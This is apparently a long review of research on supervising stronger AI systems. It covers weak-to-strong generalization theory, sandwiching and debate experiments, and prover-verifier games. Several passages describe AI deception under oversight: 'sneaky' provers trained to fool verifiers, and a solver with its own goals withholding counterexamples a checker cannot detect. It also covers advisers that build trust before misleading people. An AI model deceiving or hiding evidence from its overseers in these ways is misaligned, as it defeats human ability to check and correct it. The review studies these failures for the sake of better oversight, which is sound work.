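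Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the source of the gain in the training examples. They assume that inputs contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. The supervisor reliably labels inputs that have the easy pattern. Inputs with both patterns therefore get mostly correct labels, from which the student can learn which label goes with the hard pattern. It can then handle inputs that have only the hard pattern.

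Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, 600 have only the easy pattern, 200 have only the hard one, and 200 have both. The supervisor is right on 95% of the 800 with the easy pattern and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 86%. If the student learns the hard pattern from the 200 overlapping inputs and applies it equally well elsewhere, the student's accuracy rises to 95%. Without the overlapping inputs, every label on an input with the hard pattern would be a guess.

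Shin and colleagues tested the account on 19 datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one. They varied the share of overlapping examples in the training data, and the student's accuracy generally rose with that share. With too few overlapping examples, the student could do worse than its supervisor, and with many it came close to the strong ceiling. Because overlap can't be observed directly, Shin and colleagues estimated it from the supervisor's confidence and the similarity between examples. The estimate is noisy, and results varied between datasets.

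These proofs don't cover how training produces the student. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows the training of a small image network from random weights. In the paper's illustration, a dog's face is the easy signal and its tail, which takes up little of the picture, is the hard one. With plentiful data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but its error rose almost to the supervisor's if training continued until it matched every label. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a related split in pretrained students, which can learn a task's easy features from the supervisor and rely on their own broader pretraining for the hard ones.

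### How much a weak supervisor can give

A student can outdo its supervisor without pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove this for two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. The supervisor and the student differ only in their number of neurons. The student learns the simple, broad patterns in the supervisor's answers before the finer ones, which contain most of the supervisor's mistakes. If training stops before the student learns the finer patterns, it avoids most of those mistakes.

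The gain has a limit, however. On a scale where answering zero every time has an error of 1, the student's error is at least on the order of the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive this limit from approximate formulas that closely match their simulations. The student in their model is infinitely wide, so its strong ceiling has no error at all. That makes it possible to convert the limit into PGR, here calculated from squared error:

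| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |

Only a better supervisor can raise these figures, because the student is already infinitely large. In this model, any capability gap is tolerable if the supervisor is good in absolute terms, but no gap is tolerable if the supervisor knows almost nothing about the task.

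Oliveira and Paquette show that, in some cases, a student can reach the limit, apart from a constant factor. Suppose the input has 100 dimensions and the true answer depends, roughly speaking, on pairs of them. The supervisor's error starts to fall only once it has more than about 100² = 10,000 neurons. With a million neurons, its error is around 1/100, and a student that stops training at the right time can get down to around 1/10,000. If the supervisor has fewer than about 10,000 neurons, the student has nothing to improve on. The gain can fall short of the limit when the truth mixes simple and complicated parts, because the best time to stop differs between them.

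Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their task, yes-or-no answers depend on one hidden direction among a huge number of features, and the student's features emphasise this direction more than the supervisor's do. The supervisor has trained on so few correct labels that its accuracy is close to 50%. A student trained on enough of the supervisor's labels still becomes almost perfect, while one trained on fewer does no better than guessing. The transition between these outcomes becomes sharp as the problem grows. If the supervisor trained on n correct labels and gives the student n^u of its own, the outcome depends on whether u exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.1, for instance, a supervisor trained on 10,000 correct labels would have to supply roughly 25,000 of its own for the student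 to succeed.

The explanation is that each weak label carries a faint trace of the truth. Training adds up these traces, while the errors spread over many features to which the student gives little weight. If λ is the ratio of the truth to the accumulated error in what the student has learned, its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

This comes to 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. The student's features determine how quickly λ grows. When the student has the same features as the supervisor, this jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy does not occur, so a model cannot get beyond guessing by labelling its own data. In Wu and Sahai's simulations, which started from 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually.

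The two results can both hold because they use different measures of the student's performance. In the random-feature model, a supervisor that has learned almost nothing about the task gives answers close to zero, and the student's answers are no larger. If the truth is 1, an answer of 0.01 has nearly as much squared error as an answer of 0, but it has the right sign, which is enough for a yes-or-no question. Wu and Sahai also assume that the student's features already favour the right direction, which is a strong assumption for a task the supervisor can barely do.

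Theory also helps to explain why extra weak labels can do harm. Wu and Sahai's theorem holds only up to a certain number of weak labels, and they expect the student to start imitating its supervisor when labels far outnumber features. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from September 2026, works out the upper limit on labels for a student with the same abilities and training method as its supervisor. Both fit a linear formula with p coefficients. With p or more labels, the student can solve for every coefficient and becomes an exact copy of the supervisor, errors included. With fewer, it can recover only part of the formula, and the part it loses may contain more error than truth. If there are too few labels, though, the student loses too much of the truth. It therefore does better than its supervisor only within a certain range of label counts, which can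 split in two.

The same study also considers a student with more features than its supervisor. When labels are scarcer than the student's features, the result is similar, and too many labels erase the gain. When the student's features are scarcer, it needs more than a certain number of them to gain anything, and additional labels then help. A wider gap can therefore make the result better or worse, depending on the amount of weakly labelled data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* gives a more favourable result for students trained with a penalty on large weights. Their error may fall faster with scale than the supervisor's, so their advantage can grow.

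### What a human-blind solver lacks

All of these accounts rely on a match between the student's features and the task, but the match need not come from pretraining. In the random-feature networks, it comes from the network's design, which leads it to learn simple functions of the input first. Whether a human-blind solver could improve on weak labels therefore depends on what the labels are about.

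Suppose a translator labels rotas as fair or unfair and makes mistakes. A stronger language model trained on those labels has already read many complaints about weekend shifts, so it has features that link fairness to weekends, and the weak labels only have to elicit them. A human-blind solver has features for symmetry, divisibility and which substitutions simplify a formula, but none for what people want or resent, so the labels have nothing of that kind to elicit. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the part of a target outside the student's features "strictly inaccessible" to it. If the whole target is outside those features, Li and Cai's formula implies that the student does no better than answering zero every time, even when every label is correct.

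A solver flexible enough to acquire new features would not be stuck in this way, but it would have to learn much more from the labels. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, estimate how much prior knowledge reduces the number of labels needed. Their student learns to predict people's ratings, which depend on one direction in a space of d dimensions. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed the search to a smaller space of s dimensions containing that direction. The student then needs on the order of s^1.5 weakly labelled examples, or about 1,000 when d = 10,000 and s = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the narrowing, any method needs at least about 10,000. A human-blind solver would start without this narrowing for anything that concerns human intent.

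The kind of mistake in the labels matters too. Suppose the ward manager from the first section accepts a rota only if no nurse works more than two weekend nights. One translator knows this rule but misjudges a random fifth of the rotas. A solver that receives the days of the week as numbers could learn the rule from enough of these labels and become more accurate than the translator. It could do this without knowing what a weekend is, because it would only be filtering out random errors.

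Another translator never thinks about weekends and checks only that everyone works the same number of nights, so its labels follow the wrong rule perfectly. A human-blind solver would learn that rule and have no reason to doubt it, whereas a language model might notice that something was missing. This case is more realistic because, as Lang and colleagues point out, a weak model gives the same input the same wrong label every time, so its mistakes are not random noise. The solver can therefore make up for a translator's carelessness but not for its ignorance, which produces most of the misstatements worth worrying about.

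Sometimes the translator leaves out information that the student needs. If it numbers the days from 1 to 14 and omits the weekdays, the same table of zeros and ones can be a fair rota if day 1 is a Monday and an unfair one if day 1 is a Thursday. Suppose the manager would score these two rotas 0.9 and 0.3. Any student that sees only the table has to give both the same score, and the best choice is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.09. A language model that saw only the table would do no better, so the error comes from the translation rather than the solver.

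Weak labels might still elicit formal skills, such as choosing lemmas, the intermediate results that a proof builds on. A translator might rely on an easy pattern, labelling a lemma useful when it shares symbols with the theorem to be proved. The solver could learn that many of these lemmas also share a deeper structure with the theorem, and then identify useful lemmas that have no symbols in common with it. This is the overlap account applied to mathematics, where the solver has the features it needs. The same limits apply, so on theorems far beyond the translator, its labels would be little better than guesses, and the solver could gain from them only under conditions as favourable as Wu and Sahai's.

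If a proof checker tested its attempts, the solver would need such hints mainly on problems where it never finds a proof. Even there, relying on them calls for caution, because Burns and colleagues found falling PGR in chess and the automated study had mixed results on new tasks.

In the proposed pairing, the translator does not train the solver. If a strong solver could nevertheless learn to correct the translator's misunderstandings, a weak translator would be good enough and the gap could be very wide, but the theory gives little reason to expect the solver to learn this.

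### Whether formal problems reveal human purposes

The best objection to this argument is that people leave traces in the problems they set, so a capable solver might recover some of their purposes from formal structure alone.

In the rota, for example, the four conditions treat all seven nurses the same way, and a solver can detect this symmetry without any information about what a nurse is. If it prefers solutions that preserve as much of the symmetry as possible, it will spread each nurse's nights as evenly as it can over the fortnight. The four weekend nights make eight shifts, so most nurses would work one and somebody would work two. That rota is fair by the manager's standards, although neither the translator nor the solver took weekends into account. A solver may satisfy other human preferences in the same way, since people often want the shortest route, the simplest explanation or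 the plan that still works when one part fails, and each of these has a formal counterpart. Medvedev and colleagues' result gives the objection some support, because their student has no pretraining and still gains from a built-in preference for simple patterns.

A preference for symmetry is only a guess about what people want, though, and it can be wrong. A manager may want a newly qualified nurse to work fewer nights. If the translator leaves that out, a solver that favours symmetry will give the new nurse a full share. More fundamentally, the same formal problem can serve opposite purposes. An engineer who wants to protect a power grid and a saboteur who wants to black out a city may both ask for the smallest set of lines whose failure would split the grid in two, and the correct solution is the same for both.

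Li and Cai prove something similar for weak labels. They construct two situations with the same inputs, the same two supervisors and the same students, but with opposite true answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. A procedure that uses only the inputs and the weak labels cannot distinguish the two, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether the training helps, even with unlimited data. Their theorem is about numerical prediction, not human purposes, but the difficulty is the same.

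Li and Cai also show that the missing information can be small. Choosing the best mixture of m supervisors requires at most m − 1 further quantities about the truth, which can be estimated from a limited number of correct labels. The objection may be right to a similar extent, since structure might narrow the possible purposes of a problem to a handful, and a few answers from the manager would then identify the right one. A person would still have to give those answers, and the translator would have to know what to ask.

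Experiments could test how well formal structure alone predicts human preferences. Researchers could train a solver only on formal problems, freeze it, and fit a simple classifier on its features to predict which of two valid rotas a manager would prefer. They could then fit the same kind of classifier on the features of a language model with similar mathematical ability. If the solver's features predicted the manager's choices nearly as well as the language model's, the objection would be largely correct.

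That result would be a problem for the proposal, however, because its safety argument depends on the solver having no model of people. A solver that can infer what people want from the problems they set has at least a rudimentary one. Training the solver on the translator's judgements of human intent would have the same effect, because the solver could succeed only by learning about people. Developers who want the solver to stay human-blind should therefore hope that the objection is mostly wrong, and accept that the solver won't help the translator understand a request.

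## Experiments with people overseeing a model that knows more

If the solver won't help the translator understand a request, someone else has to catch misunderstandings by asking questions and judging the answers. Researchers have studied how well people do this when a language model knows more than they do. In some experiments people question a single model, and in others they hear two opposing sides or choose among advisers who may be lying.

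### Putting a model between novices and experts

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) starts from a practical problem with GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than most people have read, but it tended to write like a random internet user instead of giving the best health advice it could. Someone without medical training could not tell whether they were getting its best advice.

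Cotra suggested practising on tasks where somebody can judge the model's work. A sandwiching experiment has three roles. The *non-experts* know less about the task than the *model* does, and try to get good work out of it by training or questioning it. The *experts* know more than the model, but give no help and only score the work at the end. A method succeeds if the non-experts get results as good as the experts would have got. For instance, people who can't program might try to make a model write code as well as software engineers could. If a method keeps working on tasks that experts can check, that gives us some reason to trust it on tasks that nobody can.

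Cotra left out tasks like the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players wouldn't reliably recognise as good, but nobody needs to judge them, because wins and losses are enough to train it. A solver whose proofs go to a proof checker doesn't need people to judge its work either, so sandwiching is mainly relevant to the translator's part of the work.

### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They hired ten people, five for each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, comes largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions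 with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model, then another 100 without it.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Several people alone, votes combined | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Several people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

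People using the model scored about 10 points above the model's best result alone. Their largest gain over unaided people was 36 points, on the story questions when votes were combined.

These figures cover four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group. Without help, the two excluded participants had scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, well above the model. The design requires a model that knows more than the participants, which is a good reason to exclude them, but doing so also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

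The experiment departed from the full proposal by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key instead of experts. Keeping the model fixed makes the study more relevant to pairing a translator with a solver, because the translator doesn't train the solver either. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which made the task easier because they could find out which tactics worked. Nobody would have that feedback when supervising a model on questions with unknown answers.

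The participants came to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, some asked the model for definitions before mentioning the question, or presented each option as a true-or-false question in a new conversation and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for a word-for-word quotation and searched the text for it.

Even so, when the combined vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

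### How much of the gain came from checking

A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if neither checks the other's answers. Suppose the person knows 40% of the answers for certain and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55% alone. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, both on questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers on the rest, the team scores 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%. These figures are invented, but they come close to the real ones for the exam questions.

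In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the original data and found signs of this strategy. On exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right if their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm. But if people were mostly filling gaps in the model's knowledge, the benefit will shrink as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the strategy in the example would be right 97% of the time, a gain of 2 points over the model instead of 16.

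In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested 192 participants on four subjects that most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered one two-choice question on each subject, first alone and then after talking to a chat model. The researchers selected the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. They told participants that the model was usually right but not always, and taught them the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues.

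People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. Given their overall score, they must also have failed to accept a correct answer about 100 times. The 72 successes overstate their skill, because in 20 of them the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people did what an overseer should do, by drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together from several replies.

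Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. This made no significant difference overall, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants could check a model's long answers by searching the internet, and some also received guidance on what to look up. After searching, they were more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones, and the guidance did not help overall. Checking can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate, which is a serious problem if a translator relies on a person to confirm a formal statement.

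### Two experts who disagree

One way to counter a misleading expert is to add a second expert who argues against the first. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people as both judges and debaters, mostly from a university debating team. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. In a *debate*, one debater defended the correct answer and another defended the incorrect one. In a *consultancy*, a single expert defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

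Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage, which a more skilled debater might catch. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled expert would presumably hide it better. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

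The advantage did appear with AI debaters a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story question. They generated many arguments for each turn and kept the one that seemed most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. When language models were the judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did.

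Judges' prior beliefs also affect how debate compares with consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Among judges who started with mainstream views, 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong after consultancy, compared with 8.6% after debate. Sceptical judges changed their minds in similar ways under both methods.

Verified quotations are partly like a proof checker, because the judge doesn't have to trust the debater about the words in the story, only about whether the chosen passage settles the question. The comparison is limited because the judges lacked information rather than ability. They could have answered the questions by reading the story, whereas a translator might read every line of a solver's proof without understanding any of it.

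### Chess players and their advisers

Chess advice involves a gap in ability, since both parties see the whole board. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to choose from four options to judge which side was ahead in a position and by how much. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser had an Elo rating of 2335, about 850 points above the average rated participant, and was right on 75% of the positions. The other, a casual player, was right on 15%, worse than guessing.

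The strong adviser raised accuracy from 33% to 43% among the weaker half of the players and from 41% to 51% among the stronger half. Both groups could have gained two to three times as much by following the advice whenever it was likely to help. Even when weaker players knew that the advice came from the strong adviser, they kept their own answer 47% of the time when it differed from the advice. Other participants knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the expert or the casual player, and Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these participants could tell good advice from bad. However, both advisers were honest and gave answers without reasons, and participants could not ask them questions.

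There is much less evidence on dishonest advisers. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed training chess programs as friendly and hostile advisers to a third program. The third program would choose a move before receiving the advice, so that researchers could see whether the advice changed its choice.

*Deception Chess* describes an informal game in which a player rated around 850 had three advisers rated around 1550, two of whom were secretly working against the player. The player beat a computer rated perhaps 1250, but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice to build trust, and one made up a threat to the queen that turned out to be real. The player tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, which suggests that people can sometimes use advice without knowing whom to trust. But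 the computer also played badly, and in the only other game, a near-beginner lost after making a capture that the honest adviser had called a blunder. Two games are too few to show how the outcome depends on the capability gap.

### Helping people say what they want

Most of these experiments use questions that already have a right answer. A translator starts earlier, when a person wants something that nobody has yet specified exactly. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this situation. In its test, a non-expert wants a website, and a language model has to write the requirements document for the site's programmers.

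Their system splits the project into a tree of small decisions, such as what a page displays or who may edit it. At each branch, the user chooses or ranks a few options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The system records the preference and revises the rest of the tree. To score the result, the researchers wrote a detailed list of requirements for each of 37 cases, based on real websites, and measured how many of those requirements the finished document satisfied.

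| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The reported improvement of up to 54% is the relative gain from 36% to 55% in the last row. Structured questions helped every model, but helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly. Free conversation was worse than asking nothing in two of the three cases. The best document missed a third of the requirements.

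Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated the users in this table. It had the full list of requirements and instructions to reply as a non-expert would. It could therefore recognise a requirement whenever a question touched on it, while a real person often discovers what they want only when they see something they dislike. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert for ten cases, and the scores again rose as the person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but a test with one person who was given a set of requirements is very little evidence about how people with wishes of their own would do.

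Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, rewarding it for getting fewer "don't care" replies from users. The average score rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, or to 55.9% when the reward also included scores based on the hidden requirements. The "don't care" signal is still useful for a translator, because any user can supply it without knowing how to write a specification. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an early misunderstanding can shape all the later questions.

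A programmer can fill in what a requirements document leaves out, because the document is still prose, but a human-blind solver would not fill in those gaps.

### Questioning a solver in formal terms

People in these studies could ask the stronger party to define a term, quote a passage or defend an answer. A human-blind solver can't respond to such requests, so the translator has to turn every doubt into a formal problem. But a program can check the solver's answers, while debate judges had such checks only for quotations.

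In the two-week hospital rota from the first section, the translator interpreted "share the nights fairly" as four nights for each nurse. One way to test this interpretation is to try a special case, such as nurse 3 having leave in the second week. The translator sets all of that nurse's shifts from day 8 to day 14 to zero, and the solver returns a rota in which nurse 3 works four nights in the first week, because the conditions require four nights from everybody. The manager would see at once that a week's leave ought to reduce the total.

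Old rotas are useful special cases too, and testing them takes only arithmetic. The statement is too strict if a rota that everyone liked breaks one of the conditions, and too loose if one that caused complaints satisfies them all.

The translator can also look for a counterexample to something the manager surely expects, such as a day off for everyone. It asks the solver for a rota that meets all the conditions and also satisfies

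x(1, d) + y(1, d) ≥ 1 for every day d

where x stands for nights and y for mornings, so that nurse 1 works every day. Such a rota exists. Nurse 1 can work mornings on days 1 to 11 and nights on days 11 to 14, which makes fifteen shifts in fourteen days. If the conditions had ruled this out, the solver could have returned a proof, and a proof checker could have confirmed it.

This works only if someone thinks of days off. A more systematic approach is to have the solver find the largest and smallest possible value of every quantity the translator can define, and have the translator describe these extremes in ordinary language. The translator could report that one nurse might work eleven mornings and another none, and ask whether that is acceptable. The manager had asked only for the nights to be fair, and might never have mentioned mornings without seeing this. Like the structured questions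 about websites, this approach asks the manager to recognise a problem rather than write a rule. Extreme cases can be hard to find in a large problem, so a stronger solver would improve the questions without making the translator's job harder.

Rejections can also show how reliable the translator is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider specialists who can rule out one answer without knowing the right one, as a cardiologist may be sure that an illness is not a heart disease. If each question has K options, and the option that the specialist rules out is a random one of the wrong answers, then

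accuracy = (K − 1) × (share of questions where the system avoids the rejected option) − (K − 2)

Suppose a translator picks one of four possible readings of each request, and its choice differs from the rejected reading 90% of the time. Its accuracy is then 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Estimating accuracy from rejections requires almost four times as many examples as estimating it equally precisely from confirmed answers. The calculation assumes that one of the four readings is right, which is false when the translator has overlooked what the person meant.

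The same difficulty limits any method that checks a result against a list. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who reviews a stronger system's claim by testing small parts of it. If a schedule has J requirements and breaks at least one, checking a random requirement exposes a fault with probability at least 1/J. The rota has 126 requirements: 28 for staffing, 91 for rest after nights and 7 for the nurses' totals. A hundred random checks would miss a single broken requirement 45% of the time. More checks also create more chances for human error. A reviewer who misreads 1% of the entries and rejects the rota at the first apparent fault would reject a perfect rota 63% of the time in a hundred checks.

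A program can check all 126 requirements instantly, which removes both problems. But fair weekends are not among the 126, and checking against the list, by a person or a program, would not reveal that this requirement is missing.

Formal queries have a similar limitation, because questions about x and y can't cover weekends if the translator never recorded them. The best remedy is probably to show the manager complete rotas with names and dates. The translator could ask the solver for several valid rotas that differ as much as possible, so that at least one is likely to have an obviously unfair weekend, though the manager would still have to notice it. Recchia and colleagues found that checking a wrong answer can also make people more confident, and seeing several acceptable rotas might have the same effect.

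A solver with goals of its own could withhold a counterexample it had found, or return only the least alarming of many. The checker wouldn't catch this, because it verifies only what the solver returns, and an empty reply doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Such omissions are the formal equivalent of hiding evidence, which caused about half of the errors in the human consultancies. A second solver, trained separately and rewarded for finding counterexamples, would make omissions riskier for the first. This would keep the main benefit of debate, an opponent with a reason to expose faults, without giving either solver practice at persuading people.

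The rota is also an easy case because everyone understands working fourteen days in a row. If the request is for a power-grid controller, the worst case that the conditions allow may be a pattern of voltages that means nothing to the person who asked. The translator would have to work out that this pattern leaves a hospital without electricity for an hour, which requires understanding power grids as well as language. How weak the translator can be therefore depends partly on how recognisable the solver's results are to the person.

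## Training a translator to make a solver's answers checkable

How much of a result a reader understands depends partly on how clearly the stronger system writes it, and developers can train for clarity. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model (the *prover*) writes solutions, and a weaker model (the *verifier*) learns to judge them. One experiment varied the capability gap between the two models and found that the gap could be too small as well as too large.

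### A strong writer and a weak judge

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game with very simple tasks. In one, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is true, so the verifier can't trust the prover, but it learns to use the information the prover sends. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of a plus sign and the verifier looks there. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejects it.

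In the later version for language models, a successful game has two properties:

- *Completeness*: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of these solutions.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

A useful verifier must be complete, so that it accepts correct answers, as well as sound, so that it rejects wrong ones. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Anil and colleagues proved that whether the game produces a complete and sound verifier depends on the order of play. If the verifier must commit to a rule before the prover responds and before either sees the problem, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound rules. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer.

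Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, played the game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The problems were school arithmetic in words, with known answers. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, learning to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trained in two roles, which it received in its instructions. In the *helpful* role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the *sneaky* role for incorrect ones.

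The new solutions were then added to the verifier's training data, and both models started the next round from their original state. Each new verifier was therefore trained on misleading solutions that the previous one had accepted.

The reward that worked best compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average got −1. A solution above the average got the difference as a reward if it suited the role, and as a penalty if it didn't. For example, suppose four sneaky solutions, which are supposed to be wrong, score 3, 1, −1 and −3 relative to the average, and only the second reaches the right answer. Their rewards are 3, −1, −1 and −1.

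Another reward, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that did not suit its role, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise a style instead of a mistake. A very small model could indeed tell the two roles apart throughout training with this reward, but found it difficult in later rounds with the better one.

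### The legibility tax

*Legibility* is how easily a less capable checker can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. To see what happens without a verifier, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right.

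The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected about 16,000 judgements. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as they did judging less optimised solutions.

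After the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before any of this training, and far more of the solutions were correct. But accuracy rose only half as much as with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy the *legibility tax*, after Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which uses "performance taxes" for the performance a system loses when developers align it.

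The 45-second tests are reasonable evidence that training against a small language model made solutions clearer to people, which is surprising. There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their scores.

The conflict between accuracy and legibility also appears in models that were not trained with such a game. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 open models and asked weaker models to continue from partial versions of them. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B fit this pattern, ranking first in accuracy and eleventh in helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking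 ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. In mathematics, weak models were also better at judging the reasoning of the more helpful models. In graduate-level science, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the facts they needed.

Tandem training may reduce the tax. A strong model and a weaker, frozen one take turns writing a single solution, switching at random points between words, and the strong model learns from whether the joint answer is right. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model specialised in school arithmetic that used a notation its partner did not. The model's use of the notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 training updates, and the model remained more accurate than its partner.

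*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to competition mathematics. Working alone with four attempts per problem, the tandem-trained model solved 54.9% of the problems, only slightly less than the 55.6% solved after ordinary training. When the models had to alternate steps with a weaker partner, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its score and the ordinarily trained model kept 94.3%. However, the capability gap was small in these tests, because the weaker partner was the same 4-billion-parameter model before training. Nobody tested whether people found the solutions clearer.

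### How much smaller the verifier could be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game with verifiers of different sizes. They measured the capability gap by training compute:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Stable training, with much the same course at every size |
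| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the prover filled its solutions with statements that it would define useful concepts. It answered one question about a man's age with 385 dollars.

The researchers suggest a different explanation for each failure. A verifier that is too limited may be unable to judge the solutions however it is trained. If the verifier is very similar to the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes, which makes it hard for the verifier to become robust. But they caution that poor settings might explain both failures. They tuned the mixture of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data only for a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mixture for the other sizes.

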